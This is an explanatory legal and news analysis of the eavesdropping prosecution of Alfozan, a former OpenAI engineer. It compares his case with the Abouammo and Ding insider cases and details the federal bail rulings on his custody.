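The Saudi government does not appear to have commented publicly on the case by 3 December. Its only reported intervention in court is the consulate's support for Alfozan's release. According to the defence, the consulate also supported barring him from travelling abroad without the judge's approval.

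The strongest evidence for this reading would be a message assigning him a task, a payment from a state body that his investment and consulting work could not explain, or a record of an official opening one of the audio files. His 20 trips might also support it if investigators could show whom he met and what he did differently afterwards.

In October, the FBI was reportedly examining whether Alfozan had gathered information to offer the Saudi state without being asked. If he had, there might be no instruction or payment to find. Investigators would instead look for a draft message telling an official what he had, or for transcripts grouped around subjects the Saudi government cared about.

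### Private gain or a better position in a new job

Prosecutors have not committed to a foreign motive. According to Al-Monitor, they wrote in the detention memo that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve "his own business prospects", aid a foreign government, "or both".

The timing fits a personal motive well. Alfozan had an invitation to join an AI initiative, a role at an investment firm and a flight in October, and prosecutors date dozens of recordings to September. Someone starting a senior job at a new AI venture could use what OpenAI's executives said in private, even if no one in Riyadh had asked for it.

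Prosecutors have also become more specific about the recordings, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" Alfozan "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend". The passage quoted by Focal News does not include their basis for this claim. If they are right, taking notes on his own meetings would not explain much of the collection.

Investigators also reported finding parts for recording devices at Alfozan's home, and photographs on his phone of other OpenAI monitors and another conference room. According to Bot Mutiny, Pernik said Alfozan used the electronics to monitor things around the house and had been trying to upgrade his cat's smart litter box. That could explain the parts but not the photographs of monitors, although an employee might photograph a screen to report a fault or remember how to connect to it.

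Alfozan apparently did not need to bring anything to Riyadh, which is the weak point in the theory that he was trying to improve his offer. The royal already wanted him and, in the messages quoted so far, asked only for him to come. Alfozan would have been risking his job, a $2.2 million package and his citizenship for better terms on an offer he could probably have had anyway. A jury might want to know what he expected to gain, although people do take foolish risks for small advantages.

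The gain could also have been unrelated to Saudi Arabia. An employee waiting for his stock to vest might want to hear what executives said about a share sale. No filing described in the press alleges this, but it would fit the one financial concern attributed to him in the messages.

A written job offer would support the private motive, especially if its terms depended on what he could tell his new employer. A business plan or investment memo that drew on the recordings would be stronger evidence. If investigators found the transcripts untouched since the day he made them, the private motive would remain possible, but the evidence for it would be mostly timing.

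### An ordinary return home

Most of the travel evidence could fit a family with a new baby. Alfozan was about to start parental leave, his wife had an immigration deadline, and both had relatives to visit. He went to Saudi Arabia about four times a year. It is also ordinary for an engineer considering a new job to discuss it with a well-connected person there.

His lawyers describe him as settled in the United States. He came to study 15 years ago, has been a permanent resident since 2020, and has a son who is an American citizen. According to Internetua, the defence told the court that 54 people had written on his behalf, including engineers, startup founders and former flatmates.

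"Riyadh tasks" seems to conflict with part of that account. Moving home after having a child would be innocent, but the defence's argument about bail, at least, depends on his having meant to come back. An apartment and a job for his wife make a longer stay more likely. They do not show that he would have refused to return for work, and his unvested stock would have given him a reason to return.

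This reading also leaves the recorder unexplained, but the trip and the recorder may be unrelated. Alfozan could have planned a normal family visit and also bugged the room out of curiosity, ambition or a grudge. That would still be eavesdropping, so an innocent trip would help him get bail or fight any espionage charge much more than it would help him against the charge he faces.

His plans for the months after October should be easier to establish than his motive for any recording. Investigators could check whether he had given notice on his home in California, arranged to ship furniture or drafted a resignation letter. The defence could produce an approved leave request with a return date, or evidence of a citizenship interview he meant to attend. If the couple had kept their home and he had work scheduled for January, buying a one-way ticket would look much more like the habit his lawyers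 describe.

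## What earlier insider cases needed to prove

In two earlier cases in San Francisco's federal court, prosecutors had to connect a technology company's employee to a foreign government. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, after prosecutors traced payments to him from a Saudi official. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The judge later threw out the part of the verdict concerning China because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese state.

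### Ahmad Abouammo and the Saudi payments

Abouammo, a dual US and Lebanese citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. Dealing with prominent Saudis was part of his job, so contact with an official did not prove much by itself. The Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty* describes a bribery scheme to obtain and pass on user information for the Saudi kingdom and its royal family.

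According to the trial evidence, Abouammo met in London in December 2014 with a Saudi official who ran the private office of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. The official gave him a luxury watch. Abouammo then repeatedly opened the private account details of a well-known critic of the royal family and communicated with the official about that account. Details such as an email address or phone number could help a government identify an anonymous critic.

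In February 2015 Abouammo travelled to Lebanon, where somebody opened a bank account in his father's name. The official paid $100,000 into it, and Abouammo moved the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions. A second $100,000 arrived with a note apologising for the delay, which suggests the money was owed to him rather than a gift.

*SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary written for federal defence lawyers, puts the total that the official wired to Abouammo even higher, at $300,000.

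Prosecutors could show that Abouammo worked under Saudi direction by asking the jury to infer an agreement, without a written one, from the meeting, the searches of an account that interested the official, and the payments. Abouammo also helped the prosecution when FBI agents visited him in Seattle in 2018 and he gave them a false invoice to make one of the payments look like a consulting fee.

The defence said Abouammo had been doing his job and that prosecutors had not shown he was part of any conspiracy. The jury found him guilty on six of 11 counts, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). Besides the foreign agent charge, the convictions covered conspiracy, wire fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record.

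Judge Edward Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison and ordered him to pay $242,000, according to CNN's *Former Twitter employee sentenced to more than three years in prison*. The sum appears to combine two of the $100,000 payments with the $42,000 he had tried to sell the watch for. A Justice Department official called his conduct especially egregious because the information was meant to target dissidents. Recordings of OpenAI's executives could do a lot of commercial damage but would not normally put anyone in that kind of danger.

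In December 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld Abouammo's conviction for the false invoice, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 11 June 2026. It held that prosecutors had to try that charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and could not try it in San Francisco just because the FBI's investigation was based there. The ruling had nothing to do with whether he was an agent.

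In *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court. No report up to 3 December gives the appeals court's decision. Even if that court reduces Abouammo's sentence, he may gain little, because he was due to enter prison in March 2023 and a 42-month term starting then would have ended in September 2026. The ruling is unlikely to help Alfozan either, since prosecutors say he hid the recorder in San Francisco.

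### Ali Alzabarah's departure

Abouammo's colleague Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, never stood trial. Prosecutors allege that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015 for Saudi officials. Twitter confronted him on 2 December that year and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day with his wife and daughter.

A grand jury indicted Alzabarah almost four years later, along with Abouammo and an alleged go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The allegations against Alzabarah remain untested, and Abouammo's conviction does not prove them, even though the two men worked at the same company and allegedly dealt with the same official.

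The Twitter case shows how quickly a suspect can leave once an employer confronts him. OpenAI did not dismiss Alfozan until the day agents arrested him, and neither the company nor the FBI has said whether the Twitter case influenced that timing.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI files

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains large AI models. He began copying files in spring 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he transferred 1,255 documents, which prosecutors estimated at 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

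The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors sorted the material into seven categories of trade secret and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

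Ding's links to China were mostly commercial. He started taking files while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting him, and later founded his own company there, Zhisuan. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes offer money or other support to people who bring technical skills to China, and joining one is not a crime in itself. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the application and his plans to work with two state-controlled bodies as evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government.

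In December 2023, while Google was investigating him, Ding downloaded the documents to his own laptop. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing, according to the original indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury still convicted him on all 14 counts.

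### Why the espionage verdict failed

Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. He did not doubt that Ding had taken the files, but questioned what Ding had intended in taking them.

Ding finished uploading in spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies dated from that September onward. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already had that intent while uploading. One prosecutor replied that a jury could find Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. Another argued that Ding's download of the files in December 2023, when the evidence of his plans was much stronger, was part of the same continuing crime.

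Chhabria answered that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed this at trial with "a few sentences". The espionage case therefore failed partly because of how prosecutors presented it, and a differently argued case on the same facts might have been harder to overturn.

Chhabria also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give officials any secrets. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). That intent was not enough to prove that he stole the files for the government's benefit.

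Judges rarely overturn a jury in this way. Miller's (2026) *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* reports that Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. A jury may be more willing than a judge to assume that a Chinese company and the Chinese state are much the same. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says the distinction between company and state decided the case, which is mostly right but leaves out the problem of timing.

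The seven theft convictions survived. Chhabria had refused in June to overturn them or order a new trial, a ruling MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Ding's intent to benefit himself and Zhisuan was enough for those counts.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count had carried up to ten years. Abouammo received more than three times as long for passing on far less information, though he had taken bribes and lied to the FBI.

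Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. They do not fix the espionage case, because the government can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury.

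### How the public record on Alfozan compares

The entries for Alfozan below are allegations reported up to 3 December 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty.

| | Abouammo (Twitter) | Ding (Google) | Alfozan (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was taken | Private details of Twitter users, including Saudi dissidents | 1,255 documents on AI chips and data centres, in seven categories of trade secret | Dozens of recordings made at OpenAI and photographs of confidential files; any specific trade secrets are not public |
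| Proof that it was passed on | Account searches and contacts with a Saudi official, which the jury accepted as part of a scheme to supply information | None needed for the theft convictions; the defence said he never transferred the files | Not alleged |
| Payment | $300,000 wired by the official, plus a watch | No payment from the Chinese government proved | Payment for recordings or files: not alleged |
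| Government tasking | Jury found that he acted as a Saudi agent | Not proved; the judge found no sign that he meant to give secrets to officials | Not alleged; prosecutors cite contacts with a royal and Saudi officials |
| Charges | Foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering, falsifying a record | Seven counts of trade secret theft, seven of economic espionage | One count of intercepting oral communications |
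| Result | Guilty on six of 11 counts; 42 months; false-invoice ruling reversed in 2026 | Theft convictions stand, under appeal; acquitted of espionage; one year less a day | Awaiting trial |

The Alfozan and Abouammo cases differ most on payment. The official paid Abouammo during or soon after the time Abouammo had access to the accounts, and Abouammo hid the source of the payments. The Saudi state's reported help for Alfozan came only after his arrest, so it is weak evidence that anyone paid him for recordings in September.

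The messages in the two cases also differ. The official in Abouammo's case was interested in a particular critic, and Abouammo looked up that critic's account. The messages quoted so far in Alfozan's case are about his career. To make a similar argument, prosecutors would need something like a question from the royal about an OpenAI product, followed by a recording of a meeting about that product.

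Alfozan looks more like Ding in several respects. While each man worked for an American company, someone in another country was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. Each allegedly put files in personal online storage and had a one-way ticket when investigators caught up with him. Ding's ticket did not prove that he had stolen anything for China, and after the verdict Chhabria found that Ding was not a flight risk and let him remain free until sentencing.

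In the release motion quoted by Bot Mutiny, the defence treats the allegations of trade secret theft and work for Saudi Arabia as similarly unsupported, but they could be separate questions, as theft and foreign benefit were in Ding's case. That should worry the defence. If prosecutors can show that Alfozan took valuable secrets to help his own career or a private company, they would not need to prove that he sent them to anyone or that a government was involved.

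They would still have to identify the secrets. Google's engineers could explain its documents to a jury page by page, while OpenAI would have to rely mostly on recorded conversations.

An economic espionage charge might avoid the same timing problem, because prosecutors say Alfozan was already in touch with the royal in 2025, before the recordings of September 2026. It would be harder to prove whom he meant to benefit. Chhabria's reasoning would favour the defence if the royal's AI initiative is a private business, and either way prosecutors would need to connect the recordings to it.

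Chhabria's ruling does not bind other trial judges, even in the same courthouse. But prosecutors in San Francisco will know the decision well. It came less than two months before Alfozan's arrest, and may make them more cautious about charging him with helping a foreign government before they have stronger evidence.

### Why the comparison is uneven

Investigators in the Abouammo case had almost four years between Twitter's confrontation with Alzabarah and the charges, which gave the FBI time to trace money through a Lebanese bank. OpenAI found the recorder only nine days before Alfozan's arrest. Foreign bank records can take months to obtain, so the lack of a reported payment by early December is much weaker evidence in Alfozan's favor than it would be after four years of investigation.

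Ding's investigation was quicker, but by the end of his trial both sides had examined the files and questioned witnesses about them. The public record on Alfozan contains little beyond the complaint and the bail arguments.

Two trials are also a poor guide to how often such cases succeed. A suspect facing overwhelming evidence will often plead guilty, while prosecutors may never charge someone they cannot connect to a government. Cases that reach a jury tend to fall in between. Both trials became well known, partly because officials promoted them. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, celebrated Ding's verdict less than seven months before the judge overturned the espionage part.

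Another group of cases from the same court had mixed results. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California businessman, of economic espionage for selling Chinese state-owned companies the chemical company DuPont's method of making a white pigment. His business had received more than $20 million under its contracts with them, so prosecutors had both a state buyer and a record of payment. But in July 2026, after 15 years, prosecutors permanently dropped their case against one of the buyers, the Pangang Group, and three of its subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

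None of these defendants faced an eavesdropping charge like Alfozan's, which does not depend on any link to a foreign government.

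## How the court has ruled on custody

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held in jail until his trial because of the risk that he would leave for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a bond backed by Alfozan and three friends. Prosecutors asked a district judge the next day to reverse the release order. News coverage up to 5 December does not report the district judge's decision.

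### The federal bail test

Federal law favours release before trial. Under 18 U.S.C. 3142, a judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure that the defendant returns to court and doesn't endanger anyone. The judge can order detention only if no combination of conditions would be enough. "Reasonably assure" doesn't mean guarantee, so a judge can release someone who might conceivably flee.

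The judge considers the offence, the weight of the evidence, the danger that release would pose, and the defendant's history, including his family, job, finances, years in the community and record of appearing in court. The normal rules of evidence do not apply, and lawyers can describe their evidence instead of calling witnesses. The statute expressly preserves the presumption of innocence. Neither of Tse's rulings is a finding on whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

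In *United States v. Motamedi* (1985), the federal appeals court that covers California called the weight of the evidence the least important of these factors, because a judge who relies on it heavily may decide guilt before the trial. The court reversed a detention order against an Iranian citizen and US permanent resident accused of exporting military equipment to Iran without licences. It said foreign citizenship could count towards the risk of flight but could not establish it alone. Prosecutors in that court's territory must show that flight is more likely than not, and they need stronger evidence to prove danger.

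Prosecutors can ask for a detention hearing in any case of violent crime or serious drug dealing, but eavesdropping is not on that list, so they had to argue that there was a serious risk that Alfozan would flee or obstruct justice. The same appeals court concluded in *United States v. Twine* (2003) that danger to the community cannot be the only reason for detaining someone in a case like this. The prosecutors' warnings about national security could therefore help keep Alfozan in jail mainly by making it look more likely that he would flee.

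### The hearing of 19 October

Prosecutors wrote in the detention memo that Alfozan was "mere days" from fleeing when the FBI arrested him, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They said he had little incentive to stay for the case and "ample resources" to leave, including his pay from a decade in technology and at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia. They also cited his messages with a Saudi royal, his one-way ticket to Riyadh, and what appeared to be considerable support from a foreign government.

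The memo called the matter "a concern for the national security of the United States", Al-Monitor reported. The warning that he might face more serious charges was more relevant to bail.

Alfozan's lawyers proposed home confinement, GPS monitoring and the surrender of his travel documents, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). William Pernik told Tse that Alfozan would also pledge about $1 million from a US investment account, which he called "almost the entirety" of what his client owned. News reports do not give the balance of the Saudi accounts. If it was large, Alfozan could have forfeited the American money and still lived comfortably in Riyadh.

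Pernik also argued that Alfozan, who had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November, was "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream". 凤凰网, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Pernik contrasted him with a visitor or tourist.

The citizenship argument had become weaker by the time Pernik made it. Immigration officials would be unlikely to approve an application while a felony charge was pending, so citizenship was probably no longer weeks away. But to become a citizen, Alfozan would almost certainly have had to stay and win his case. How strong a reason that gave him to stay depended on whether he still wanted to live in the United States, which the two sides disputed.

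Pernik added that Alfozan's wife was willing to come back and held a visitor visa valid until 2033. Her return would have removed one reason for him to go to Riyadh, but the judge had no practical way to make her use the visa.

Alfozan did not speak during the hour-long hearing. Tse found a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear. He saw "a real threat" that the case would be over once Alfozan left, according to WIRED's account as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so American prosecutors would have little hope of getting Alfozan back if he fled there. They could charge him with failing to appear, which carries up to five more years in prison, but the charge would have little effect if he never returned.

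### The Saudi consulate's offer

Much of the October hearing concerned a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles, but reports differ on what the consulate had offered. EconoTimes reported that the defence's filing said the consulate would cover any bond the judge set. Fortune reported that, at the hearing, counsel described a government guarantee of $1 million. WIRED described an offer to work with a bail bonds firm. These may all be the same arrangement, since such a firm would normally want somebody to promise to cover its losses if Alfozan disappeared.

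Tse treated the offer as having no upper limit. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" he asked, according to The Jerusalem Post. He said it looked like "a blank check" and called it "problematic".

A bond discourages flight because the defendant, or people he cares about, would lose money if he fled. If the consulate paid, Alfozan would lose nothing by leaving. A higher bond would not help, because the consulate would pay that too. Section 3142 requires a judge to refuse money or property as security if, because of its source, it would not reasonably assure the defendant's return. Lawyers call an inquiry into the source a Nebbia hearing, after a 1966 case. News reports do not mention a formal one here, but Tse was asking a similar question.

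Tse had a similar doubt about Alfozan's own $1 million. He questioned whether Saudi Arabia would reimburse Alfozan if he fled and forfeited the money, according to the Associated Press. A defendant would probably struggle to disprove that, since a government can repay almost anyone. Tse said he was "more interested in people from his family wanting to put up assets".

His reasons also included the Saudi government's alleged purchase of one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and child, Focal News reported. This was a weaker reason than the consulate's letter because a relative had booked the flight Alfozan's wife actually took. The defence says the relative paid for it with his own money, according to EconoTimes, which cites Fortune.

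The letter may have hurt Alfozan more than it helped. It was meant to show that he could meet any bail, but it also gave prosecutors written evidence that a foreign government would spend any amount to get him out. Tse questioned whether he was an "asset" for the kingdom. The defence could fairly have answered that Saudi officials have offered bail money for other citizens.

Such an offer also failed in 2013, when the Saudi government put up $2 million for a former student accused of hiring his roommate to kill a bar owner in Missouri. The Associated Press' *Saudi man denied bond after $2M posted by govt* reports that the judge refused to free him because he had lost his student visa, and no sum could guarantee that the US government wouldn't deport him before the trial. Alfozan has a green card, so immediate deportation was less of a worry, but Tse was concerned that he would leave voluntarily.

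### The release of 24 November

David Rizk filed the release motion about a month later. Judges can reopen a detention hearing when there is new information that matters to the decision. The motion relied on what Rizk described as the prosecutors' admission that they had found nothing new on trade secrets or Saudi Arabia. The warning of more serious charges had helped justify detention in October, but as of 24 November there were no reports that prosecutors had filed such charges.

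In reply, prosecutors repeated that Alfozan had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", words they had also used in October, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. They said Rizk's motion "blithely dismisses the seriousness" of the charge, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, and described the recordings on Alfozan's computer. The recordings were new and potentially serious evidence, but they bore more on what he might have done at OpenAI than on whether he would come to court.

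Tse ruled for the defence. He said the government's case, which was limited to intercepting oral communications, did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, according to an AFP summary of the New York Times report carried by Deccan Chronicle. After saying there was "no spy story" to talk about at that point, he added, "The government doesn't have that," The Jerusalem Post reported.

The Post reports that Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying on OpenAI for the Saudi government, and the judge's quoted remarks support that. But the article's opening sentence goes further than any of his reported comments. It leaves out the Saudi government and says that prosecutors had not shown enough proof that Alfozan "was actually spying" on the company at all. Tse did not reject the footage, the chatbot prompts or the audio files, and he did not need to decide whether they proved that Alfozan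 had bugged the room.

The fairly short term Alfozan would probably face if convicted of the present charge helps explain why a judge could find serious evidence of eavesdropping and still release him. The sentencing guidelines start at a matter of months for a first offender, and he had already spent about six and a half weeks in jail, which would count towards any sentence. By fleeing, he would risk his savings and his life in the United States to avoid the rest. He would have much more reason to run if he expected an economic espionage charge. The words "right now" suggest that a new charge could change Tse's assessment.

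The new bond also addressed part of Tse's October objection. It was for $1 million, with $500,000 to come from Alfozan and three long-term friends guaranteeing the rest, and the reported terms included no money from the consulate. Tse had asked for people close to Alfozan to put something at risk, but his reported reasons concern the lack of an espionage case, so it is only an inference that the friends' guarantee influenced him.

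The total was about the same as the pledge Tse had turned down in October, but Alfozan himself was now putting up half of what he had offered then. If he fled, three friends would owe up to $500,000 between them, perhaps enough to cost one of them a house. Reports do not name the friends or say how they would divide the debt. Saudi Arabia could in theory repay them as easily as it could repay Alfozan, so the new arrangement did not completely remove the problem. But to flee, he would first have to leave his friends with the debt and trust someone else to pay it.

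Rizk said his client would wear an ankle monitor, and Tse barred Alfozan from leaving Northern California. That area includes San Francisco's international airport, from which he had planned to fly to Riyadh, so the travel limit depends heavily on the monitor and on whether he can get a passport. News reports of the November terms do not mention his passport, though he had offered in October to surrender his travel documents and judges commonly require it. Surrendering a passport is a weaker safeguard when the defendant is a foreign citizen, because his consulate can usually issue a replacement.

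A monitor can show officers where someone is, or that he has removed it, but it can't stop him from fleeing. Alfozan would still have to board an international flight before anyone caught him, which would be difficult for an ordinary defendant but easier for one with a government's help. Prosecutors say he might have such help, and their argument against release largely depends on it.

### The motion to revoke his release

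Prosecutors filed their challenge on 25 November, the day Rizk expected Alfozan to leave jail. KQED quotes their argument that he was still "disincentivized to stay in the United States to see this case through". They wrote that his communications with Saudi officials "create an incentive for him to abandon" the country. In effect, they argued that Tse had been right the first time and that nothing relevant had changed since October.

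The defence replied that Alfozan had complied fully with the conditions of his release and was not a flight risk, Focal News reported. If he left jail when his lawyer expected, he had been out for about eight days by the hearing on 3 December. The judge could give his compliance some weight without treating it as proof that he would stay, because the period was very short and a defendant planning to flee would also have reason to comply until he left.

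The word "revoke" is slightly misleading. Judges can revoke bail under section 3148 when a defendant breaks a condition or commits a new crime, but press reports mention no such allegation against Alfozan. The challenge appears to fall under section 3145, which lets prosecutors ask a district judge to cancel or change a magistrate judge's release order. Good behaviour, which would almost fully answer a claim that he had broken the rules, only partly answers a claim that Tse should never have released him.

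The district judge does not have to defer to Tse. In *United States v. Koenig* (1990), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a district judge must review the evidence afresh and decide independently. The judge can rely on the evidence Tse had or hear more. Tse's change of mind may therefore matter less than the evidence behind it, and both sides can strengthen the cases they made to him.

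Another Saudi case in San Francisco shows how a release order can be delayed. In late 2019, a magistrate judge in Seattle ordered Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter manager later convicted as a Saudi agent, released on bond with GPS monitoring. Prosecutors, who were supposed to bring him to California, appealed, which put the order on hold. District Judge William Alsup accused them of "torpedoing" the process and gave them a week to get him there, Courthouse News reported.

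Alsup then ordered Abouammo's release, and prosecutors asked a second district judge, Edward Chen, to reconsider. They pointed to Abouammo's dual citizenship, his father in Lebanon and his possible access to money there, according to Courthouse News. Chen looked at the evidence again and freed him. "He's not taken any steps to flee," Chen said, as quoted by The New Arab. Abouammo stayed for his trial in 2022.

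Abouammo's release is encouraging for Alfozan, since Abouammo faced the foreign agent charge that prosecutors have not brought against Alfozan. It also weakens any suggestion that an alleged connection to Saudi Arabia is enough to keep a defendant in jail. But Abouammo had lived in the United States for 20 years and kept returning from trips abroad even after he knew about the investigation. Alfozan made his many past trips to Saudi Arabia before he had any reported reason to fear arrest, and he had a one-way ticket for the following week when agents came for him.

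If Alfozan did hide the recorder, he learned on 5 October that somebody had taken it, and he was still in the country four days later, which suggests that he did not panic. His lawyers could hardly make this argument without assuming that he was guilty, and prosecutors would answer that he already had a flight on 12 October.

Coverage up to 5 December does not name the district judge or report a ruling on the motion. The judge could have ruled from the bench, as Tse appears to have done in November, or taken time to write a decision. The judge could also leave Alfozan free under stricter conditions, since Section 3145 lets prosecutors ask for different terms. A judge worried about the monitor could confine him to his home or require more of his own money. Whoever loses can appeal to the court that decided Motamedi's case.

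### The January trial date

Jury selection is still due to begin on 20 January, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of CNBC's report on the November release. No later report up to 5 December mentions a postponement.

The date limits how much longer the custody dispute can matter, but sending Alfozan back to jail could still affect his defence. He and his lawyers may need to review hundreds of audio files, check when and where they were recorded, and compare them with his calendar. That is much easier in a law office than during jail visits, especially if OpenAI insists on restrictions to protect their contents.

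Federal law also normally requires a detained defendant's trial to begin within 90 days of the start of continuous detention, not counting time spent on motions and certain other delays. If Tse had kept Alfozan in jail after his arrest on 9 October, the 90 days would have ended on 7 January, plus any excluded time. Prosecutors could then have kept him in jail until a jury was chosen only by showing that enough days did not count or by starting the trial earlier than planned.
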